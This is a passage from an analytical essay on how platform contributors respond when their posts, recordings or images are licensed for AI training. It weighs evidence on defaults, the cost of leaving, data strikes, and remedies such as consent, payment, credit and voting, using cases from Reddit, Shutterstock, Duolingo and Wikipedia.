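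Google had licensed members' posts and was also sending new readers to those posts, some of whom wrote comments. That increase would have hidden the loss of a member who stopped posting in protest. These figures do not separate members who objected to the licensing from those who did not.

### Members who do not know

Some contributors stay because they do not know how their data is being used. Ajmani and colleagues interviewed three researchers, three developers, three activists and three people who supply or label data. One interviewee is a volunteer moderator on a site whose posts train language models. She knew this partly because she is also a researcher, and said her fellow moderators were not thinking about it. Another had worked as a paid content moderator without realising that the work was training an AI system.

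Ajmani and colleagues use Sabrina's case to describe the *reluctant data contributor*, someone who would withdraw their data from AI training if they knew about it and could refuse. They think many unaware contributors would withdraw theirs too. One interviewee stopped labelling images for small payments after a batch of border-crossing photographs made her think about how somebody might use her work. But the researchers recruited partly through advocacy mailing lists and moderators' forums, where people with grievances are easy to find, so their twelve interviews can show that reluctant contributors exist and what their position is like, but not how common they are.

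A strong reaction can also look weak when few contributors know about the breach. Suppose that a fifth of the members of Joan's site learn about the deal from the newsletter and that 40 per cent of those readers stop uploading. If readers and non-readers had uploaded equally often, total uploads fall by only 8 per cent, and the company might conclude that hardly anyone minded.

### Defaults that decide for people

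Even people who know about a new use often leave their settings unchanged. The best measurements concern website owners, who can ask AI developers not to train on a site's contents, usually by adding a line to a file called robots.txt. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3,445,751 websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. The share that opted out ranged from 0.7 per cent in Germany to 3.8 per cent in the Czech Republic.

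Lawenda then matched the files against templates that web companies write for their customers, to find out who had made the choice. Company defaults accounted for 15 to 78 per cent of the opt-outs, depending on the country. When a company opted its customers out unless they objected, 60 to 95 per cent of its customers' sites carried the signal, but at most 2.1 per cent of customers switched it on when they had to do so themselves.

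Archived copies of 25 shops that used the Czech shop-building service Shoptet show that the opt-out line first appeared on 23 of them between August and September 2026, which suggests that Shoptet added it to all its shops at once. The differences between these companies' customers therefore may not reflect different views about AI. Anyone who treated each signal as an owner's decision would have concluded that thousands of Czech shopkeepers had turned against AI within weeks.

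Shopkeepers differ from Joan in that many small shops may want AI assistants to find them, and a product page rarely means as much to its owner as nine years of recordings. But the difference between 60 per cent and 2 per cent is so large that defaults very probably matter on contributor sites too. If Joan's company included everyone in AI training unless they objected, it could truthfully report that nearly all its members had stayed in. If it had instead left everyone out unless they signed up, it could have reported that almost none had joined. An opt-out that is hard to find or use adds to this effect. England's care.data leaflet, for example, came without an opt-out form. Lawenda calls a signal that a company sets for its customers *delegated consent*, and notes that failing to act does not show what someone wants.

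### The cost of leaving

Sabrina knew that her work as a moderator helped train AI and objected to that use, but she kept moderating. She had lost faith in how the company used her work, but she still had faith in the community, which she said meant a lot to her. As she saw it, she could keep control of her data only by leaving.

Joan's position shows why loyalty to a group can keep people on a platform whose owner has angered them. If she leaves, the beginners lose the person who tells them which warbler they have heard, so much of the harm from her protest would fall on the members she likes. An angry but loyal member might therefore keep correcting beginners but cancel a paid subscription or refuse to test new features, and a count of uploads would not show either form of protest.

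Loyalty to a group also helps explain what happened at Reddit. App users who disliked the decision could install Reddit's official app and find the same subreddits there, though often without their saved lists and settings. Moving to another site meant losing the subreddits too. Lemmy, a smaller site with a similar design, grew from 1,385 active users to 68,947 between June and July 2023, then fell back to about 32,000. Some subreddits moved together, which makes leaving easier because each person's friends come too. Waltenberger and colleagues also cite research on academics who left Twitter for Mastodon after Elon Musk's takeover, then drifted back because Mastodon was not a good enough substitute. In the formula for uploading, a poor alternative lowers the trust people need to stay.

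Many contributors who say they are leaving a platform keep posting there. In the master's thesis *How Do Terms of Service Influence Social Media Users Dynamics*, Liu (2026) studied X (formerly Twitter) after it announced in October 2024 that new terms would let it train AI on users' posts. Only about 20 per cent of those who said they were moving elsewhere stopped posting altogether. The artists, writers, programmers and scholars in the sample wrote 2,038 posts in the month before the announcement, 3,336 in the next month and 2,148 in the month after that.

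The 20 per cent figure is very uncertain. Liu ended up with 24 accounts, so it describes five people at most. Five other accounts had dropped out because they no longer existed, X had suspended them or Liu could not retrieve all their posts, so anyone who left by deleting an account would be missing. An American presidential election also fell in the middle of the period, and people left X for political reasons as well. In Waltenberger and colleagues' larger sample, which gives a better estimate, activity fell by just under half among those who had threatened to leave.

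Some of those who stay are resigned. In *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper surveyed 1,506 American internet users about marketing. They found that 58 per cent wanted control over what marketers could learn about them but had come to accept that they had little. Liu believes that many X users were gradually worn down in the same way, but inferred this from their posts rather than asking them.

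### Members who do not mind

Some people stay because they see nothing wrong with the new use. They include the birdsong recordist who wanted an open-source tool to use all 7,500 of his uploads and the programmers who thought free reuse was the purpose of Stack Overflow. A Reddit member who writes about living with an illness so that others will read it may be glad that Google's summaries bring more readers.

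Waltenberger and colleagues think most Reddit users did not care much about the apps. They think the protest looked larger than it was because moderators who felt unappreciated could close whole subreddits, whatever the other members thought. Few users left, which fits this explanation, but the researchers worked from activity records and did not ask anyone about their motives. Many members may have agreed with the moderators and still found the official app tolerable.

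Many Reddit members are concerned about AI. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to search 5.7 million posts from 1,000 subreddits and flagged 575,000 as being about harm from AI. About three in ten of the flagged posts they checked were mistakes, so the number is too high, and they had picked the subreddits where such complaints were most common. Most of the complaints probably had nothing to do with licensing. But anyone who complains about AI on Reddit also adds to the archive that Reddit sells to AI companies.

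Contributors may stay because they don't mind the breach. This explanation suits a platform best, but it also takes the most evidence to establish. Before claiming it, the platform has to show that contributors knew about the deal, could easily have refused, and could have gone elsewhere without losing much.

### Bargaining by withholding data

One person leaving may change little, but many people leaving together might change more. In *Data Leverage* (2021), the computer scientist Nicholas Vincent and colleagues described the power that the public has over technology companies because those companies depend on its data. People can hold a data strike by withholding or deleting their data. They can also poison it, as the programmers who replaced their answers with gibberish did, or give it to a rival company. Such collective action applies Emerson's idea of a coalition of weaker parties to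 data, and in principle it would let contributors bargain for payment or a veto.

A strike needs many people, as a calculation with invented figures shows. The wildlife-sound model in *MetaPerch* was trained on 1.55 million recordings, and Joan's 200 would be one in 7,750. Suppose a model's error rate halves whenever its training data grows tenfold. The model would then make about 0.004 per cent more errors without Joan's recordings, 3 per cent more without a tenth of all the recordings, and 23 per cent more without half of them. A small group has power only if it holds something scarce. Twenty people who have made nearly all the recordings of one rare warbler could matter more to a developer than thousands who record robins.

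Even a large strike mostly affects future material, since AI firms keep what they have already copied. Reddit's contributors are better placed than Joan because buyers want a steady supply of new posts. A long strike would also reduce Reddit's advertising revenue, which is most of its income. But if a strike won a veto for everyone, people who had kept posting would benefit as much as the strikers, without having lost their community during the strike. The conditional cooperators in Zurich would probably join only if they saw others joining.

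The Reddit blackout of June 2023 came closest to a large-scale data strike. Moderators could close a subreddit without persuading each member to stop posting, so members didn't have to wait for one another to act. But the closures locked out the subreddits' own members as well as the public, and the old posts stayed on Reddit's servers, so Reddit could wait. In Lawenda's data, one company's default setting produced 78 per cent of the Czech opt-outs, so a sympathetic platform can bring about the mass refusal that contributors struggle to organise themselves.

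### What staying and leaving can show

The Reddit figures give a rough estimate of how much staying reveals about trust. If each fall in daily activity is taken as the share of people who left, which probably exaggerates departures, then 55 per cent of those who had threatened to leave stayed, as did 79 per cent of the other app users. If an app user was equally likely to have made the threat or not, learning that they stayed would raise the chance that they had never threatened to leave from 50 to only 59 per cent. Staying is therefore weak evidence of trust, even among people who cared enough about an app to post about it.

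Leaving is also weak evidence that a contributor felt betrayed. Reddit lost about 715 daily active app users, and only 34 of them had publicly threatened to go. Some of the rest may have been angry and said nothing. Others may have left because their app had stopped working, they had less time, or an AI system could now answer their questions.

A researcher can learn more by changing one circumstance at a time and watching who reacts. The table shows changes Joan's company could try with randomly chosen members who have kept uploading.

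| Why a member might have stayed | What to change | What she would do if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| She does not know about the deal | Tell her plainly | Object or upload less |
| A default decided for her | Ask her to choose, with no option already selected | Often refuse |
| Leaving costs too much | Let her refuse AI training without leaving | Refuse and keep uploading |
| She does not mind | Any of these | Carry on as before |

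A member who feels resigned might also carry on as before, because she expects the company to ignore her refusal. To find this out, the company would have to ask her whether she believes it will do what it says.

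## Whether consent, credit, payment or a say in decisions restores cooperation

If Joan's company wants its lost members back, it could ask permission before the next deal, share the fee, credit recordists or let members help make decisions. Each remedy suits a different complaint, so the company may spend a lot of money on the wrong one and still not satisfy Joan.

### Asking permission

Asking for consent addresses contributors' complaint that the platform decided without them. If the request names a purpose, it also gives them a specific promise to hold the platform to.

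Wildemann and Ambach (2026), in *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, tested two ways of asking people to donate their chatbot conversations. They built a chatbot that answered questions about upcoming Swiss ballots, using Apertus, an open-source language model from two Swiss universities. After trying it, 205 residents of Switzerland decided whether to donate their anonymised conversation for training an open-source model. The questions people ask before a vote can reveal their political views, which Swiss law treats as sensitive data.

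All participants read a short explanation. Some also saw a label, styled like a food nutrition panel, that described where the model came from and how it protected privacy. Some had to fill in a consent dashboard before deciding, specifying how much of the conversation researchers could use, for what purpose, and where and for how long they could store it.

| What participants saw | Participants | Agreed to donate |
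|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 50 | 90.0% |
| Explanation and label | 53 | 90.6% |
| Explanation and dashboard | 45 | 93.3% |
| All three | 57 | 93.0% |

Overall, 91.7 per cent agreed to donate. Wildemann and Ambach conclude that the label and the dashboard made no difference. This is too strong, because only 17 people refused and the results are compatible with the dashboard halving the odds of donating or quadrupling them. The label also did not make people feel noticeably better informed, so the experiment provides little evidence about what real transparency would do.

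The dashboard made people feel more in control, and the settings they chose are more informative than whether they donated. Of the 102 people who used it, 73.5 per cent would share the full conversation, but 67.6 per cent would allow only academic research and 59.8 per cent wanted the data deleted once the research was finished. With a yes-or-no button, a platform would have counted nearly all of them as willing and might later have sold their data to a company. A dashboard can therefore prevent uses that donors did not agree to, even if it doesn't attract more donors.

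When 120 participants explained their decisions, they most often mentioned improving AI, helping democracy, supporting research, or having typed nothing personal. Wildemann and Ambach suggest that who asks for data, and for what purpose, matters more than the design of the consent form. Their experiment could not test this because every participant dealt with the same non-commercial Swiss project. But the idea fits Martin's finding that a data broker's use of data affected trust more than its safeguards did.

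The result is also a poor guide to how contributors would respond to a platform they no longer trust. Nobody in the study had a grievance against the people asking for data, and the researchers recruited about half the participants through LinkedIn, university networks and personal contacts. Another 79 people started the survey but did not finish it. Counting them all as refusals would lower the donation rate to 66 per cent. Participants learned only afterwards that the researchers had not kept any conversations.

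Joan's company would be asking permission from people whose work it had already licensed without their consent. They might ignore a dashboard because they don't believe the company will respect the settings. Or a dashboard might matter more to them than to the Swiss participants, since many would need reassurance before agreeing. DeviantArt's experience points to the first possibility, because its artists kept posting less after it stopped including their work in AI training by default.

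Permission is worth less if it comes late. In July 2021, Shutterstock, which sells photographs and other media for their creators, launched datasets for training AI. It didn't add an opt-out until January 2023, and that covers only future datasets.

Permission also binds only the platform that asks for it. *AI, Copyright, and the Commons* (Hollich, 2026), a slide presentation for Creative Commons, summarises a German case that the photographer Robert Kneschke brought against LAION, a non-profit that compiles training data. The court held that non-profit research bodies may copy works from the web for this purpose. In the United States, one court has treated AI training as fair use and another has not. Even if Joan refused her own company's request, somebody else could still copy her wren.

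### Sharing the fee

Payment addresses the complaint that a platform kept all the gains. Shutterstock puts an average of 20 per cent of what it earns from data licences into a Contributor Fund, which it divides according to how much of each person's material is in the datasets. It does not show contributors which of their pictures it included, so they cannot check their share.

The payments can be tiny. According to PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023), Kneschke asked 58 other photographers what they had received and found a median of $0.0069 per picture. At that rate, a photographer with 2,112 pictures, the median in the survey, would get about $15, and Joan would get $1.38 for nine years of recordings.

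Paying contributors a share of revenue also exposes them to a volatile market. In the third quarter of 2026, Shutterstock's revenue from data, distribution and services was $15.8 million, 76 per cent less than a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Shutterstock Q3 revenue falls 33% to $173.9M* (2026). This category includes more than data licences, so the contributors' fund may not have shrunk by as much.

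In September 2026 Adobe paid a bonus to contributors whose work it had considered for training its image generator, Firefly. The amount depended on how much material each person had supplied and how many licences that material had generated in the same year, and Adobe kept the final decision. It also temporarily lowered the minimum payout from $25 to $1 for recipients, which suggests that many bonuses were small.

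Paying by volume rewards someone who uploads forty near-identical photos of a sunset. Paying partly by sales favours work that customers like, which may not be the work that improves a model. Under either method, a birder with the only clear recordings of a rare warbler could earn less than one with a thousand recordings of robins. A platform could pay more for scarce material, but it would need to know what a developer's model lacked, and developers have little reason to reveal that.

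Some contributors want better terms. Photographers whose pictures were in Unsplash's AI release were three times as likely as its other photographers to join its paid programme, which forbids AI training. But they and the people who sell through Shutterstock already think of their pictures as something to sell, whereas Joan has never thought of her recordings that way.

### When money drives out goodwill

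In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), the British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued that paying for blood discourages people who would have given it freely. Economists call it *motivation crowding* when a payment weakens a motive that was already there. A donor can take pride in giving blood for nothing, but may feel badly paid if given a few pounds for it.

The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested whether payment increases effort in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000). Israeli school pupils went from door to door in pairs collecting for charity. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average. Pairs promised 1 per cent of what they collected, paid from the researchers' own money, averaged 154 shekels, and pairs promised 10 per cent averaged 219. In another experiment, however, students answering test questions did better with a substantial payment for each correct answer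 than with none. Money can therefore increase effort, particularly on a task that people don't regard as a good deed.

Later research on blood donation only partly supports Titmuss. A 2008 Swedish study by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson found that offering a small payment almost halved the share of women willing to become donors, but had no clear effect on men. The drop among women disappeared when people could give the payment to charity. A 2013 review of field studies by Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim found that 18 of 19 rewards, which included gift cards and T-shirts, increased donations. Whether payment discourages contributors therefore depends on the reward and the people, and a platform can reduce the risk by letting contributors donate their share.

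In an experiment reported in *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data*, Alizadeh and Gilardi (2025) asked American users of X whether they would share an archive of their activity there. One group could only donate it, while others could sell it for between 25 cents and $1.75, either to a single buyer or on a marketplace with many buyers. In the first of two surveys, each with 1,250 people, the offer of money raised willingness by 12 to 25 percentage points. Willingness was 6.8 points higher on a marketplace than with a single buyer.

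In the second survey, people were 5.5 points more willing to sell to university researchers than to small or medium-sized companies, a gap that chance could explain. A tool that stripped out sensitive data had no clear effect. These results fit poorly with social contract theory, which predicts that people care who receives their data. But in both surveys, most of those who refused said they worried about who would use the data and why, a concern that an offer of 50 cents does not address.

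Joan gave her work as a gift, but these participants had never thought of their X archives that way, so they had no goodwill for the payment to reduce. They came from Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for money, and learned at the end that no data would be transferred. The experiment shows that a small payment can persuade people to sell something they don't much value, but the company would be offering Joan $1.38 for something she made with care and gave away.

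### Duolingo's volunteers

In 2021 the language-learning company Duolingo tried to replace volunteer work with paid work. More than 1,000 volunteers had helped to build its courses, including Welsh, Navajo and Hawaiian. Duolingo ended the programme, put $4 million into an award fund for them, and invited them to apply for part-time paid work. It said it no longer felt fair to rely on volunteers when it made money from the courses, and that it could not impose strict deadlines and templates on people working for pleasure.

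If every volunteer took a share, the fund paid an average of at most $4,000 each, and volunteers could donate their share. This is much more generous than Shutterstock's fund, and Lee reports that some volunteers were pleased that the company had recognised their work. The payment addressed the complaint about gains but created a new one about control, as other volunteers were upset at losing access to courses they had built, being unable to finish what they had planned, and seeing less qualified people take over. They also feared that the company would neglect languages with few learners.

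Lee studied 460 of the volunteers, of whom about 37 per cent applied for paid work. Those who had contributed most regularly were the most likely to apply, and did more per hour once hired. So did former team leaders and forum moderators. Volunteers who had joined in the community's chat channel were also more likely to apply, but they did less per hour. Lee attributes their lower output to the loss of the informal company they had enjoyed. This finding is shaky because Lee adjusted for the fact that Duolingo hired only some of the volunteers, and chance could explain the result in a version of that adjustment that ignored how many learners each course had.

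Six months later, Duolingo surveyed its paid workers and received 33 replies. Three-quarters had a regular work routine, but about 30 per cent reported difficulties with the change. Some disliked tracking their time and weren't sure whether they could chat with colleagues while logging hours. One wrote that "volunteering was a more rewarding experience". The survey left out volunteers who had refused the jobs or failed to get one, so it probably understates the dissatisfaction.

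Duolingo's wages secured the lessons it needed but did not restore the old cooperation, because the volunteer community no longer existed. If Joan's company hired its ten best recordists, it might get plenty of good recordings, but beginners would have lost most of the people who used to correct them for free.

### How payment can increase displacement

Payment may also make it easier for a platform to stop protecting contributors' other rewards. In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) show how this can happen, using a mathematical model of a site that sells both creators' work and AI images trained on that work.

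In this example, which uses invented figures that follow the model's formulas, a site has two photographers, one better than the other, and 100 customers whose tastes range evenly from one photographer's style to the other's. A photograph by the better photographer is worth £8 to a customer whose taste matches it exactly, and one by the weaker photographer is worth £6. Each photograph is worth less to customers whose tastes are further from its style. An image from an AI trained on both photographers' work matches everyone's taste and is worth £7 to each customer. The photographers get half the money from their sales. The weaker one needs £25 to make staying worthwhile, and if she leaves, the site can no longer train on her pictures.

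| | Site doesn't pay for training | Site must pay for training |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a photograph | £5.00 | £7.50 |
| Price of an AI image | £7.00 | £7.00 |
| Customers of the weaker photographer | 10 | 0 |
| Customers of the better photographer | 30 | 5 |
| Customers for AI images | 60 | 95 |
| Weaker photographer's income | £25 | £166 |
| Better photographer's income | £75 | £185 |
| Site's income | £520 | £351 |

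If the site doesn't pay for training, the weaker photographer's only income is from sales. The site therefore keeps photographs cheap enough for ten people to buy hers, which earns her exactly the £25 she needs to stay. If the site must share half its AI income equally between the two photographers, her share is enough to keep her on the site. The site no longer has to protect her sales, so it raises the price of photographs, and most customers switch to AI images even though the AI is no better or cheaper than before.

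Payment leaves both photographers better off but makes the customers and the site worse off, and the site would not pay unless the law required it. The difference between paying and not paying grows as the AI improves. The photographers keep the same number of customers without payment, but with it they eventually sell nothing and their only income is their share of what the AI earns.

The result depends on several assumptions. The photographer's threat to leave protects her only if leaving takes her pictures out of the training data, for example when a licence expires or the AI needs a constant supply of new work. Joan's threat protects her much less, because the AI firm already has her recordings. In extensions of the model, Luo and colleagues find that sales can recover if customers have to work hard to get the AI image they want. If the site pays according to quality, a displaced photographer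 whose pictures add little to the AI may leave after all.

The model is a useful warning because it shows that photographers could earn nearly seven times as much and still lose their audience, since they would have no customers. A photographer who wants money should welcome the payment, but one who joined the site so that people would look at her pictures would not get the mutual benefit she expected.

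### Credit

Credit is easy to give, and open licences often require it, so contributors can reasonably see its absence as a broken promise. Credit may also bring them readers, as Google's AI summaries seem to have done for Reddit, though the study of those summaries could not separate the effect of credit from that of sending people to the page.

AI products can usually credit only work that they look up or display, not work that they were trained on, and this limit applies to Stack Overflow's answers. Stack Overflow required companies that bought its data to promise attribution, but this did not satisfy its members. In June 2026 the picture agency Getty Images announced a deal for OpenAI to display its pictures. In *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*, Gould (2026) notes that the deal raises questions about the fair treatment of artists. Crediting photographers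 beside their pictures would not settle how much of the fee they should get.

Credit hardly matters in Common Voice, a project run by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Since 2017 volunteers have read sentences aloud and checked one another's recordings, so that anyone can train speech-recognition software on them. Mozilla releases the recordings under CC0, which doesn't require credit. Volunteers know from the start that they are supplying training data, so AI training is not a secondary use. They can still be surprised by who uses it, because CC0 lets an advertising firm or an arms manufacturer train on their voices as freely as a university. In October 2025 Mozilla moved the downloads to its new Mozilla Data Collective, where groups that supply datasets can set their own terms.

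A lack of credit could leave Wikipedia with fewer volunteer editors. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs the site, reported in October 2025 that visits by people had fallen by about 8 per cent in a year, partly because AI summaries were answering readers' questions elsewhere. It warned that fewer visitors could mean fewer editors. A link beneath an AI answer helps only if people follow it, so a platform that negotiates for credit should ask how many visitors the credit will bring.

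### A say in decisions

The Foundation also sells AI companies and other large users a fast, reliable feed of Wikipedia's articles through Wikimedia Enterprise, which opened in 2021. In January 2026 it announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity were among the customers. They pay for the feed, not for permission to use the articles, which anyone can copy for free under an open licence. The money supports the non-profit, and editors get no share.

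This arrangement avoids much of what angered people at Stack Overflow. The Foundation published its plans months before the launch and invited editors to comment, and no customer gets exclusive rights. Some editors still disliked the idea of a commercial product, and the Foundation did not give them a vote on it.

Editors had more influence in June 2025, when the Foundation proposed a trial of AI-written summaries at the top of articles. They objected so strongly that it paused the trial almost at once. This shows contributors having a say more clearly than the consultation over Enterprise does, because their objections changed the Foundation's decision. But the Foundation depends on its editors every day, whereas a company that has already sold its archive can more easily ignore its contributors.

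Experiments suggest that a vote can itself increase cooperation. In *Institutions and Behavior* (2010), Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman had American students play a game in which each could gain by letting a partner down. The students then voted on whether to fine people who did so. The computer sometimes applied the result of the vote and sometimes imposed a rule regardless of it. The fine increased cooperation more when students had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it, even allowing for the possibility that groups that vote for a fine are more cooperative anyway.

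A website that lets contributors vote on how their recordings are used has to decide how to allocate votes. If each account has one vote, newcomers with a single recording could outvote the people who built the collection. If votes depend on uploads, a few prolific members could vote to sell everyone else's work. A contributor who loses the vote may still object to her own recordings going to an AI firm, so voting works better alongside an individual right to refuse.

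Asking contributors for their views and then ignoring them can also backfire. In the 1970s the psychologist Robert Folger found that people who could state their views sometimes felt worse about an unfair result than people who could not. He called this the frustration effect. Stack Overflow members could vote on the company's announcements, but the AI partnerships went ahead despite their votes against them.

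### Apology, denial and changing course

A platform that has lost contributors' trust might hope that an apology would be enough to restore it. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks, 2004) tested whether apology works better than denial. Participants watched a recorded job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return in her last job. Some heard that she had not known the rules well enough, a failure of competence. Others heard that she had done it knowingly to please a client, a failure of integrity. She then either apologised or denied responsibility.

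Apologising repaired trust better than denial after a failure of competence, but denial worked better after a failure of integrity. Kim and colleagues attribute this to people judging the two by different standards. Even a competent accountant makes mistakes, so an apology and a promise to learn can outweigh a mistake, but an honest accountant is not supposed to cheat at all, so an apology for cheating mostly confirms that she is dishonest. In a second experiment, denial worked badly if evidence of guilt emerged later.

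This advice is of little use to Joan's company. It licensed the archive deliberately and announced the deal in its own newsletter, so it can't honestly deny the deal, and it would have to apologise for a choice rather than a blunder. iNaturalist was in a much better position because its director could truthfully deny that Google had bought members' data and apologise for a clumsy announcement, which was a failure of competence. At least one angry member decided to stay after a long conversation with him.

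Participants in the accountant experiment had no history with the accountant and lost nothing by her conduct. *Promises and Lies* (Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow, 2006) came closer to Joan's situation because its participants played repeated rounds of a game with money. Players whose partner had kept the money several times learned to trust again when the partner began to behave well, and a promise to change sped up the recovery. But if the partner had also lied to them, trust never fully recovered, even after an apology, a promise and a run of good behaviour. Members who think the sign-up page misled them would therefore be harder to win back than those who only dislike the deal.

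Reversing the policy does not necessarily undo its effect on contributors. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied Israeli day-care centres that introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, and parents kept arriving late after the centres dropped the fine. They seem to have learned from the fine that lateness was something they could buy. Likewise, a company that cancels an AI deal has still shown its members that it regards their recordings as something to sell.

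Artists on Lofter stayed less active even after the platform withdrew its image generator within two days. Such a quick reversal may show only that a platform wants to avoid bad publicity, and members can't tell whether it will try again once the criticism fades.

Joan's alternatives may have changed too. In the formula for uploading, her best alternative was worth 1, so she needed to put the chance of the company keeping its word at 0.6 or higher. Suppose she leaves for Xeno-canto, makes friends there and becomes its authority on warblers, so that her alternative is now worth 3. She would then need to put the chance at 0.8 or higher before uploading to the old site again. If an apology and a cancelled deal raise her estimate from 0.5 to 0.75, that would have been enough to keep her before she left, but it is too low to bring her back.
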